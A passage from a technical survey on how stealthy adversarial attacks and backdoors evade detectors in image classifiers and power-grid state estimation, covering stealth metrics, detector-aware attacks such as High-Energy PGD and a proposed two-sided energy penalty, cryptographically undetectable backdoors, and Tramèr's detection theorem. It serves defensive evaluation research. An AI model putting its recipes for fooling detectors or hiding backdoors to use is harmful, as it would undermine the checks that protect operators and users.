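A two-sided test flags any input with an energy below −15.92 or above −8.08. Each threshold flags 2.5% of clean inputs, which keeps the false positive rate at 5%. The test catches 33% of these attacks.

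| Attacked energies | AUROC, high energy suspicious | Caught by a one-sided 5% test | Caught by a two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean −9, standard deviation 2 | 86% | 44% | 32% |
| Mean −12, standard deviation 4 | 50% | 21% | 33% |

Even the one-sided test catches 21% of the second attack, four times as many as random flagging would. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and here the thresholds at which the detector does worse than chance cancel out those at which it does better. If the defender uses the energy's distance from −12 as the score instead of the energy itself, the AUROC rises to 70%.

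The two-sided test catches fewer of the attacks that only raise the energy than a one-sided test for high energy does. A one-sided test is better only if the defender knows whether the attack raises or lowers the energy, which varied with the attack and the classifier in the experiments with PGD and FGSM.

Flagging both extremes can also miss attacks. If the attacked energies have a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of only 1, almost all of them lie well inside the accepted range, and the two-sided test catches about 0.01% of them. These energies are suspicious because they are too close to the average, so flagging the range that contains the middle 5% of clean energies would catch 10% of them.

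### An attack that was too clean

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) contains a real example, from electric power grids, of data that fit too well. Grid operators estimate the voltages across a network from noisy measurements, then check how closely the estimate fits. They square the difference between each measured value and its fitted value, divide by the variance of that sensor's noise, and add up the results. Liu, Wu and Liu call this total the residual energy. It is different from the energy score, which is computed from a classifier's logits.

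In a standard test network with 14 connection points, the normal residual energy is around 41, which is the number of measurements minus the number of unknown voltages and angles. A faulty sensor makes the fit worse, which raises the energy, so the usual check flags energies above 56.9 and ignores low ones.

The attacker in this study trains a neural network to produce false measurements that resemble historical ones. Such a network learns the predictable part of the data and tends to leave out the random noise. The false measurements therefore fit the operator's equations unusually well, with a residual energy of around 8. If the network makes no systematic errors, a residual energy of 8 means that about a fifth of the normal noise variance remains.

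The usual check caught almost none of these attacks, with an F1 score of 0.003. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Changing only the decision rule, to flag low totals as well as high ones, raised F1 to 0.971. Four learned detectors that had scored at least 0.989 on older kinds of attack scored 0 on this one.

The attack was harmful despite the good fit. On the most affected power line, the median error in the estimated flow was 4.9 megawatts, about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation.

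The F1 of 0.971 would be much lower in practice, because the test used equal numbers of normal and attacked samples. With one attack in 10,000 samples and a false positive rate of 5%, only about 0.2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every attack. F1 dropped to about 0.64 when errors in different sensors were correlated, because the operator's formula assumes independent errors.

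The attack is detectable only because its designer aimed for a low score, when a typical score would have been harder to detect. An attacker who took the noise into account could add simulated noise to the false measurements until the total is back near 41, and the two-sided test would probably stop working. Liu, Wu and Liu leave this kind of attacker for future work.

### Why matching one score is not enough

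An attacker who matches the energy distribution perfectly has defeated every detector that sees only the energy. A detector that looks at something else may still work. In this invented example, clean and attacked inputs each come in two equally common types:

| Input | Logits | Energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, type 1 | 15, 11, 10 | −15.0 | 0.98 |
| Clean, type 2 | 3.93, 3.93, 3.93 | −5.0 | 0.33 |
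| Attacked, type 1 | 13.92, 13.92, 13.92 | −15.0 | 0.33 |
| Attacked, type 2 | 5, 1, 0 | −5.0 | 0.98 |

Suppose half of the clean inputs have an energy of −15 and half have −5, and the same is true of the attacked inputs. Confidence also takes two values, high and low, each in half of the inputs in both groups. The clean inputs with low energy all have high confidence, while the attacked inputs with low energy all have low confidence. A detector that uses either score alone can't beat random guessing, but one that uses both makes no mistakes. The total variation distance between the clean and attacked distributions is zero for each score alone and 1, the maximum, for the pair.

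Any test of the energy is also a test of the input, since the defender can compute the energy from the input. The distance between the energy distributions is therefore never greater than the distance between the input distributions. Khazraei and colleagues use the same rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't increase when the detector receives less information.

Two distributions of inputs may match on one score and still be completely different, although every score must match if the distributions themselves do. Researchers who call an attack stealthy should therefore specify what information the detector has. For example, an attack with ordinary logits might leave odd pixel patterns that a detector could find by examining the image directly.

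### Escaping detection and still succeeding

An attacker who changes nothing is strictly stealthy, so a useful definition also has to require the attack to work. Khazraei and Pajic call an attack (ε, α)-successful if it remains ε-stealthy and moves the system at least a distance α from where it should be.

Khazraei and colleagues prove that attacks on a drone can meet both conditions, even for an arbitrarily large α. The attacker only has to falsify the GPS readings and needs no model of the drone. The proof assumes that the drone's control system is stable in the sense that two flights that start in different states but face the same disturbances become alike exponentially fast. The better the controller corrects differences, the more easily it satisfies this assumption, so a good controller doesn't rule out a stealthy attack.

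For classifiers, the corresponding measure is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) calls this the undetected rate. It argues that the true positive rate alone isn't enough, because a detector doesn't need to catch attacks that fail. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) calls it the joint success rate and reports it at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common.

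Gursoy and Mansard set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, and call the resulting joint rate JOINT@5. Fixing this false positive rate matters because a detector that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect result. JOINT@5 therefore isn't comparable with a joint rate measured at another threshold.

Suppose three attacks each alter 100 images, and the detector uses the same 5% threshold throughout:

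| Attack | Misclassified | Misclassified and unflagged | Share of successes that escape | JOINT@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 20% | 18% |
| B | 20 | 16 | 80% | 16% |
| C | 60 | 36 | 60% | 36% |

Attack A fools the classifier most often, attack B most often avoids detection once it has succeeded, and attack C does the most damage to the system as a whole. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) recommends reporting the success rate and the escape rate along with the joint rate, since neither of the first two describes the defended system by itself.

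The joint rate also depends on which images it includes. *A Few Large Shifts* counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. With all images included, the joint rate starts above zero. For example, if a classifier gets 20% of clean images wrong and the detector flags 5% of those errors, the joint rate is 19% before any attack.

### Models that look normal

A stealthy backdoor has to remain hidden in the model as well as in the inputs. The usual evidence for this is that accuracy on clean images hardly changes. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) trained 19 backdoored versions of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 93.4% and 95.0%, compared with 94.7% for the clean network. Some backdoors fail even this test. On CIFAR-100, the WaNet backdoor reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8%.

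Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models behave alike. They can agree on every prediction and still have different energies. Accuracy on a sample of ordinary inputs is also weak evidence of how a model behaves on inputs that rarely occur in the sample. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could add a backdoor that approves any application whose requested amount ends in digits that follow a secret pattern. The bank would be very unlikely to find the backdoor by testing the model on past applications.

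Their definition of undetectability is much stricter than equal accuracy. The attacker trains a backdoored classifier and keeps a secret key that makes it possible to change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test is almost equally likely to flag a backdoored classifier and an honestly trained one. TPR − FPR must therefore be negligible, as in ε-stealth, but the test examines models instead of inputs.

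"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. The total variation bound covers detectors with unlimited computing power, but this definition considers only efficient ones. Two kinds of model can therefore be far apart in total variation and still count as indistinguishable, just as an encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be unreadable without the key.

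The definition has two versions. Black-box undetectability assumes the tester can only send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs, while white-box undetectability assumes the tester also has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a backdoor of each kind.

The black-box backdoor works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Random inputs almost never contain a valid signature, and without the key it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

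The white-box backdoor works with a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features. Training draws random weights for a single hidden layer, keeps them fixed, and fits the output layer to the data. The attacker changes only how the random weights are drawn, so that they contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the decision. Finding the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

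Triggered inputs may still be detectable despite these results. A defender who finds the signature check inside the first kind of model can use it to recognise every triggered input. With the second kind, the attacker adds the same key to every triggered input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can work out the key. The classifiers in these proofs output only a binary label, so the proofs don't establish whether a triggered input would have an unusual energy.

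The white-box proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas developers normally train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. Still, if an undetectable backdoor exists for a training method, an attacker could deliver a classifier that seems identical to one the method produced but has an adversarial example near every input. This holds even if the method guarantees that its classifiers have no adversarial examples, so no efficient test of the finished model could certify that it is robust.

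A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. The method works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and if the defender keeps adding noise, the classifier eventually becomes useless on clean inputs. Training the network further is less reliable, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps don't change it.

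### Measurable traces of backdoors

For the backdoors that attackers use in practice, nobody has a proof of undetectability, so researchers measure the traces they leave. Tajalli and colleagues call these traces footprints. They compared ten attacks on four image datasets, using measures from three places:

- in the input, how much the trigger changes the image;
- in the features, how clearly the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images separate;
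- in the parameters, whether the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive or influential channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern.

They ranked 76 backdoored networks by each measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of +1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed rankings.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation within a dataset |
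|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 |
| Features with features | +0.61 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 |
| Input with features | −0.09 |
| Input with parameters | −0.28 |

How much a trigger changes the image is a very poor predictor of how well its features blend in. The negative correlation with the parameter measures suggests a trade-off, in which attacks with subtler triggers tend to leave more concentrated traces in the network.

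BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in the image, was the stealthiest attack in the input. Adap-Patch, designed to make triggered and clean features overlap, was the stealthiest in the features. Grond, designed to spread the backdoor over many channels, was the stealthiest in the parameters. Grond was also the most balanced across all three, but where it was least stealthy, it ranked only around the 42nd percentile.

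An attack may also have a small footprint, and so look stealthy, because its backdoor doesn't work. With 5% of Imagenette's training images poisoned, BppAttack succeeded on 73.6% of triggered images, and the trigger changed the network's internal activity by 59.2 on the paper's scale. With 0.3% poisoned, the change was only 0.4, but the network had not learned the trigger and the attack succeeded on just 1% of images.

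The main result still holds when failed attacks are excluded. Tajalli and colleagues repeated the ranking without the 15 networks whose attack success rate was below 60%, and then without the 25 below 80%. The same three attacks won each time. At the 80% cutoff, the winners in the features and parameters each had only one network left, so those two results are less certain.

The footprint also depends on when someone measures it. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus attack changes pixel values by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps in the training images but by up to 48 in the triggered test images, so the trigger is much fainter for someone reviewing the training data than for someone screening test inputs.

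Evading one defence doesn't prove that an attack is stealthy. When Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences, each was most sensitive to the kind of footprint it was designed to find, and none worked as a general measure of stealth. They recommend reporting the attack success rate with at least one measure from each place an attack can leave a footprint. They did not include the energy score, so their results don't show which of the ten attacks would have ordinary energies.

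### Visible triggers and visible noise

A trigger that people notice immediately can look ordinary by some measures of what happens inside the network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, estimated how much information the last hidden layer holds about the image and about the prediction. Their stealth score is the average difference in these estimates between the attacker's target class and the other classes at several stages of training, so a lower score means a stealthier attack.

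With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets had the best score of six attacks, 0.28, even though its trigger is a visible patch. FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, where people can't see it, had the worst score, 0.55. An attack that keeps the correct labels scored slightly better than BadNets when less of the data was poisoned and on photographs of house numbers, although it poisoned a different share of the images.

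This seems to conflict with the results of Tajalli and colleagues, who found that patch triggers leave large footprints in both the features and the parameters. But the two studies measure different things. In the plots by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the BadNets images form a separate cluster in the hidden layer, where a detector could find them. A cluster can contain a normal amount of information and still be in an unusual place. "Model-level stealth", like stealth in general, therefore covers more than one property.

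Test-time attacks also vary widely in how visible they are to people. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) showed clean and attacked images to 127 people and asked how altered each one looked. They tested four black-box attacks, all of which use the classifier's confidence scores. SimBA tries small changes one pixel value at a time, and SimBA-DCT does the same with the image's frequencies. Square adds square patches of noise, and ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, blurs its changes to smooth them. The researchers also trained a detector for each attack on the frequencies in the images.

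| Attack | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" | AUROC of the frequency detector |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 73% |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 50% |
| SimBA | 27% | 63% |
| Square | 9% | 96% |

SimBA-DCT was the hardest attack for people to notice but the second easiest for the detector to catch. The comparison isn't exact, because the images in the survey had half the pixel budget of those given to the detector. Panebianco and colleagues describe ECLIPSE's 50% as perfect stealth against this kind of detection, but that figure comes from one detector and one set of features. A different detector might do better, as the two-score example shows.

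People also sometimes judge unaltered images to be altered. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher alteration ratings than other participants did to every kind of image, including unaltered ones. Ratings of attacked images therefore mean little unless they are compared with the same people's ratings of clean images. SimBA-DCT did well because its attacked images and the clean images received very similar ratings.

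## Attacks optimised against the score

An attacker who can compute the energy score can make it part of the attack. The argument that this defeats an energy detector has four premises:

1. The score is a differentiable function of the input, so the attacker can work out which pixel changes raise or lower it.
2. The attacker knows which score the defender uses.
3. Close to most images there is another image that the classifier gets wrong and that has an ordinary score.
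4. An attack can find that image by pursuing both goals together.

Differentiability is hardly in doubt for the energy score. Its slope with respect to the pixels is

∇E(x) = −Σ pₖ · ∇fₖ(x)

which is the average slope of the logits, weighted by the softmax probabilities, with the sign reversed. An attacker who runs PGD already computes slopes through the same network, so adding the energy costs almost nothing. Knowing the score isn't much to ask either, since the formula is public and has no parameters apart from the threshold.

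Whether a suitable image exists is less obvious. The attacker can only change pixels, within a small budget. Setting the logits directly would make the problem trivial, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the prediction. Having thousands of pixel values to adjust and only two requirements to meet suggests that a suitable image probably exists, but only experiments can confirm it. PGD also follows the gradient of a single loss, so the attacker has to combine the two goals into one loss, and a poor combination can make the attack fail even when a suitable image exists.

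### High-Energy PGD

Beadini and Masi wrote an attack of this kind against their own detector, which flags low energies. High-Energy PGD keeps PGD's steps and pixel budget but maximises

loss + λ · E(x)

where λ sets how much the energy counts. Since the cross-entropy loss equals E(x,y) − E(x), this is the same as

E(x,y) + (λ − 1) · E(x)

Ordinary PGD has λ = 0, which keeps the −E(x) term that pushes the energy down. At λ = 1 the term vanishes, and the attack only lowers the logit of the correct class. Beadini and Masi use λ = 1.2, which leaves +0.2 · E(x) and so pushes the energy up slightly.

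The dog photograph shows the effect. Suppose again that the attacker can move the logits directly, starting from 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse, with an energy of −4.17. After ten steps:

| λ | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Confidence in "cat" | Loss | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8, 7.3, 1.6 | 99.7% | 9.12 | −7.28 |
| 1 | −6.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 73% | 8.31 | −2.31 |
| 1.2 | −6.4, 0.9, 0.5 | 61% | 7.86 | −1.43 |

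All three attacks succeed, and the last two reach nearly the same loss as the first without lowering the energy. They overshoot and end well above the clean energy because the cat and horse logits never rise in this example. In a real network the logits share features, so a pixel change that lowers one of them usually moves the others too, and the attacker has to find a good λ by trial. Beadini and Masi call the choice of λ crucial.

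With λ = 1.2, the energies of attacked and clean imagenette images largely overlapped. As the number of steps grew, the average energy stayed roughly constant while the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 14%, then 1%, then zero. Plain PGD was only slightly faster, lowering accuracy to 8% at the same number of steps that High-Energy PGD took to reach 14%. Beadini and Masi conclude that the attack makes their detector worthless, but they support this with histograms and give no detection rate. A detector can still do somewhat better than chance when the histograms largely overlap.

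The λ = 1 version appeared earlier, in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which attacked a WideResNet using E(x,y) alone. Zhu and colleagues wanted better training examples for a classifier that can also generate images, and weren't trying to evade a detector. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the ordinary attack. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 78.54% to 0.10%, compared with 0.08%. So an attacker can drop the part of the loss that lowers the energy with almost no effect on the attack's success. The paper reports only accuracy for this test, so we can't tell from it where the energies ended up.

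High-Energy PGD is the wrong attack against a defender who flags high energies. An attacker facing that defender needs a negative λ, to lower the energy. This is easier, because once a wrong class has the highest logit, raising that logit both strengthens the misclassification and lowers the energy.

### Scores that end up too ordinary

The most direct recent test comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They attacked several detectors for ResNet-18 classifiers, each time optimising against that detector's own score, with a budget of 8/255. They kept 1,000 images per run on which the attack had produced the intended wrong class, and counted how many the detector accepted. These are the results for the energy score, averaged over three runs:

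| Dataset | AUROC | Attacked images flagged at a 5% false positive rate | Attacked images accepted in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.92% | 0.60% | 99.27% |
| House numbers | 7.00% | 2.37% | 97.00% |
| STL-10, ten classes of larger photographs | 1.16% | 0.07% | 99.93% |

The last two columns don't add up to exactly 100% because the threshold came from a separate calibration set. Softmax confidence did no better, with 97.17% to 99.90% accepted.

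An AUROC of 2% means that nearly every attacked image looked more normal than nearly every clean one, so a defender who reversed the score would get 98% on the same images. The attack beat a detector that flags only one end of the scale by pushing scores to the other end, much like the false power-grid measurements that fitted too well. The experiment is strong evidence against one-sided energy detectors but provides little evidence about two-sided ones.

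A two-sided test probably wouldn't hold for long. The attacker can replace the energy term with a penalty that is zero inside the accepted range:

penalty = max( 0, |E(x) − m| − w )

Here m is the middle of the range and w is half its width. Once the energy is in range, the penalty has no slope, so the attack's remaining steps target only the classifier. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used a one-sided penalty of this form against a detector based on estimated density. Their penalty dropped to zero when the attacked image's density exceeded the median for the training images. Nobody seems to have published the two-sided version for the energy score, but High-Energy PGD is similar enough to suggest that it would work.

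### Attacking three scores at once

One defence is to combine scores, in the hope that an attacker can't evade them all. Gursoy and Mansard tested this by giving an attacker full access to their TriScore, which combines energy, boundary fragility and consistency.

The attack runs 40 steps with a budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images for each classifier. It increases the cross-entropy loss while lowering the TriScore, and λ again sets the balance. Gursoy and Mansard scale both slopes to length 1 before combining them, because otherwise the larger one would dominate. The fragility measure divides by a slope, so computing its exact slope would require second derivatives. To avoid these, they recompute the divisor at each step but treat it as a constant when calculating the direction to move.

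The table gives JOINT@5, the share of images that are both misclassified and unflagged at a 5% false positive rate. The last column is the share that the classifier got wrong before any attack.

| Classifier | λ = 0 (detector ignored) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
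| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

At the best λ for each classifier, the attack succeeds on 86% to 99% of images, up from 16% to 77% when it doesn't account for the detector. Almost every image fools the classifier, and nearly all the failures are images that the detector catches.

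The results at λ = 0 are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If nearly all of the λ = 0 images fooled Swin-T, TriScore must have flagged more than 80% of them. Yet across the ten attacks that weren't optimised against the detector, it flagged only 6.8% of images on the same classifier at the same false positive rate. Gursoy and Mansard don't explain the difference. The jump from 16% to 99% may therefore be partly due to the λ = 0 images being unusually easy to detect, although the 99% doesn't depend on this.

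At λ = 4 the attack achieves almost nothing. Its joint success rate is close to the clean error rate, so it mostly helps images that the classifier already got wrong evade detection. PGD moves every pixel a full step in one direction or the other, so when evasion and raising the loss require opposite directions, the step can help only one of them. If the gradients of the two goals were unrelated, a λ of 4 would move roughly 92% of pixels in the direction that helps evasion and only 58% in the direction that raises the loss, compared with 50% for random steps.

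In practice, changing the label and evading detection conflict at first. While the classifier still has the right answer, the easiest way to make an image look more normal is to make the classifier more confident in that answer. This lowers the energy, widens the top class's lead and makes the prediction more stable under flips and crops. Too much weight on evasion therefore keeps the image on the correct side of the boundary. A small λ avoids this by letting the image cross the boundary first. Once the label has changed, the goals no longer conflict, because making the image look more normal now makes the classifier more confident in the *wrong* answer.

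There is also good reason to doubt that adding more scores of this kind would help, because confidence in the wrong class improves all three at once. Gursoy and Mansard found that images optimised against TriScore evaded plain energy, the maximum logit, softmax confidence, generalised entropy and a gradient-based score at least 99% of the time, although the attack hadn't targeted any of these separately. At this setting, each detector flags 5% of clean images but at most 1% of the attacked ones, so the attacked images again look more normal than real ones. This attack lowers the energy, whereas High-Energy PGD raises it, so Beadini and Masi's detector might catch some of these images.

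*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports similar results for detectors that measure how far an image's internal features lie from typical ones. Attacking one such detector also defeated another that used the same features. An attack whose objective covered two layers reduced detection to 0% for every detector that relied on a fitted distribution, and it still succeeded every time. One detector flagged 100% of the attacked images, but its designers had set the threshold on the data used to fit the detector, and it also flagged 77% of new clean images.

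### Ten detectors in 2017

Researchers were already optimising attacks against detectors in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Some of the detectors used a second neural network, some looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or internal features, and others checked whether the prediction stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network.

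For detectors that are themselves networks, they merged classifier and detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". The extra logit is

(D(x) + 1) · largest ordinary logit

where D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. Provided the largest logit is positive, the extra class then wins exactly when the detector would flag the image. Any standard targeted attack on the merged classifier now has to fool both parts. The formula looks fussy, but it keeps the extra logit on the same scale as the others, which gradient descent needs.

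Their attack on a randomised detector shows what happens otherwise. That detector switches off random units in the network (dropout), runs the image 30 times, and flags it if the answers vary too much. Their first attack used the merged-classifier approach, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Had they stopped there, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. No weighting of the two goals worked, because the measure of variation came from probabilities, which change by orders of magnitude. They then picked a set of fixed random versions of the network and attacked the sum of their losses, looking for an image that all of them would get wrong in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time.

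So a failed detector-aware attack is only weak evidence that a detector is robust, because the attacker may have combined the goals badly. A successful attack shows that the detector can be evaded. Testing against such attacks seems to have become ordinary practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far had already used four of them in *GraphRectify* (2026), and *USAD* (2026) tests its detector with an attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. USAD's statistic compares a whole batch of inputs with clean data, so the attack optimises the batch together, and pooling evidence over many inputs doesn't by itself protect the detector.

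### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, given unlimited computing time, a defender who only has to notice that something is wrong can withstand attacks at most twice as large as those a defender who must classify the input correctly can withstand.

In the theorem, a "detector" is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or refuses. From such a detector Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, it works as follows:

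1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the given one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct. A detector robust at 8/255 would therefore yield a classifier robust at 4/255. A similar argument turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, although that detector also rejects some clean images.

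The theorem doesn't give anyone a usable classifier, because the construction has to search an enormous number of images and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. Tramèr argues that the theorem should still make us suspicious of very good detectors. The construction needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked *training* images. This argument rests on a judgement about the field that the proof doesn't establish. Anyone who expects brute-force search at test time to make classifiers far more robust has less reason to be surprised by a very good detector.

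The theorem can be combined with a simple bound to check a detector's reported results. A detector's robust accuracy is at least the classifier's clean accuracy minus both the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One of the 12, by Raghuram and colleagues, had even been tested against adaptive attacks. It had 95% clean accuracy, 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks at a Euclidean distance of 4, which implied a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a distance of 2. The best known classifier had 10% accuracy at that distance, so the attack used in the evaluation was probably too weak.

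Beadini and Masi's result fails the same check if it is taken as a claim about every attack. They report catching 98.38% of attacks at 8/255 with 1.62% false positives. If that held for every attack, pairing the detector with a classifier that is 90% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images would imply about 87% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the highest figure Tramèr cites is 79%. Results with High-Energy PGD confirm that the 98.38% detection rate applies only to standard PGD.

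The theorem also bears on whether an attack can fool the classifier and keep an ordinary score. If no misclassified image near a clean one had an accepted score, an ordinary network with a threshold on its energy would amount to a robust classifier, though one that might need a long search to classify an image. That is possible, but it would be very surprising, because the energy is a simple function of the logits.

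### What detectors still offer

Many attackers know less than the ones in these experiments. Carlini and Wagner tested this with digit classifiers by giving attacker and defender different halves of the training data. Against an undefended classifier, the attacker's images still worked 98% of the time, but their average distance from the originals was 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who had the classifier itself. Adding the detector with the extra "adversarial" class raised that distance only to 5.3, so keeping the classifier secret helped the defender much more than keeping the detector secret. Keeping the energy score secret must help even less, except for hiding which end of the scale the defender flags.

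Detectors can also raise the attacker's costs without stopping the attack. These are the average Euclidean distances that Carlini and Wagner needed when they had full knowledge of each defence:

| Detector | Images | Undefended | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detection network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Estimated density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network reading internal features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
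| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On digits, changes start to be visible at distances near 3.7. On CIFAR-10, people couldn't see the changes even after a fivefold increase in distance, so the increase matters only if something else limits the attacker. Dropout was the only defence Carlini and Wagner did not call completely broken, and they considered randomisation the most promising direction. Randomisation forces an attacker who has the network to find images that work on many networks, which is nearly as hard as attacking without access. Gursoy and Mansard likewise suggest random or non-differentiable ways of combining their scores. The non-differentiable option is weaker, since treating the awkward divisor as a constant was enough to defeat TriScore.

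Training the detector on detector-aware attacks helps more than any choice of score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true label from images that fool the original. The detector flags an input when the verifier assigns low probability to the classifier's answer. Under attacks that target both networks with a budget of 8/255, this detector accepted between 51% and 58% of attacked images, while a detector using the energy score accepted at least 97%. Without the adversarial part of the training, the verifier-based detector accepted 99.8% on CIFAR-10. By Tramèr's bound, the results with adversarial training imply that a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 can exist on CIFAR-10, which is plausible.

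The verifier was less accurate than the classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images (85.70% against 93.43%), and the system has to run two networks. The verifier also did badly against an attack that limits Euclidean distance instead of the change per pixel, accepting 95.63% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on house numbers, but only 37.60% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a failure to generalise across kinds of perturbation, but the size of the perturbations allowed may explain part of it. On a 32 by 32 image, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, and this attack was allowed 3.0. On a full-size STL-10 image of 96 by 96 pixels, the same change gives 5.2, so the Euclidean attack was the smaller one there.

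Attackers can also target the detector itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, altered in-distribution images so that the detector would reject them, and out-of-distribution images so that it would accept them. A perturbation budget of 1/255 and ten steps were enough to make several standard detectors fail badly. In their example, a car's detector rejects a real stop sign and the car doesn't stop. As a defence, they trained on altered versions of both kinds of image, and reported an AUROC improvement of 58.4% on CIFAR-10. Neither the joint success rate nor the bypass rate includes these attacks, since the classifier's answer may be correct.

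Certified detectors prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed on a particular image. The guarantee holds even against attackers who know everything about the detector, but so far it covers only a minority of images. Tramèr cites a certified detector for CIFAR-10 with a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, and a certified classifier with 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector therefore achieves about the same accuracy as the classifier against attacks twice as large, which matches the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem relating robust detection to robust classification.

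## Attacks that act on every input and attacks that wait for a trigger

Papers call an attack "input-independent" for three different reasons. The attacker may add the same change to every input, may have altered the model, or may cause an effect that appears even on inputs nobody has touched. An attack can have one of these properties without the others:

| Attack | Same perturbation for every input? | Model altered? | Effect on untouched inputs? |
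|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on each image | No | No | No |
| Universal perturbation | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | No perturbation needed | Yes | Yes |

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that makes a model err on most inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for leading image classifiers, are barely visible to people, and often work on networks other than the one they were computed for. The attacker computes the perturbation once and then only has to add it to each new image, whereas PGD has to compute gradients for every image.

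In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker interferes with training so that the model behaves worse on all inputs, which makes the *effect* input-independent. With universal perturbations and fixed triggers, only the *perturbation* is input-independent. A paper could therefore correctly describe a backdoor with a fixed trigger as input-independent, because of its perturbation, or as trigger-conditioned, because of its effect.

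The last column of the table matters most for detection. If the effect appears on untouched inputs, every input the defender sees carries some evidence of the attack. If it appears only on inputs the attacker has altered, the attacker decides how often the defender sees any evidence.

### A trigger that nobody taught the model

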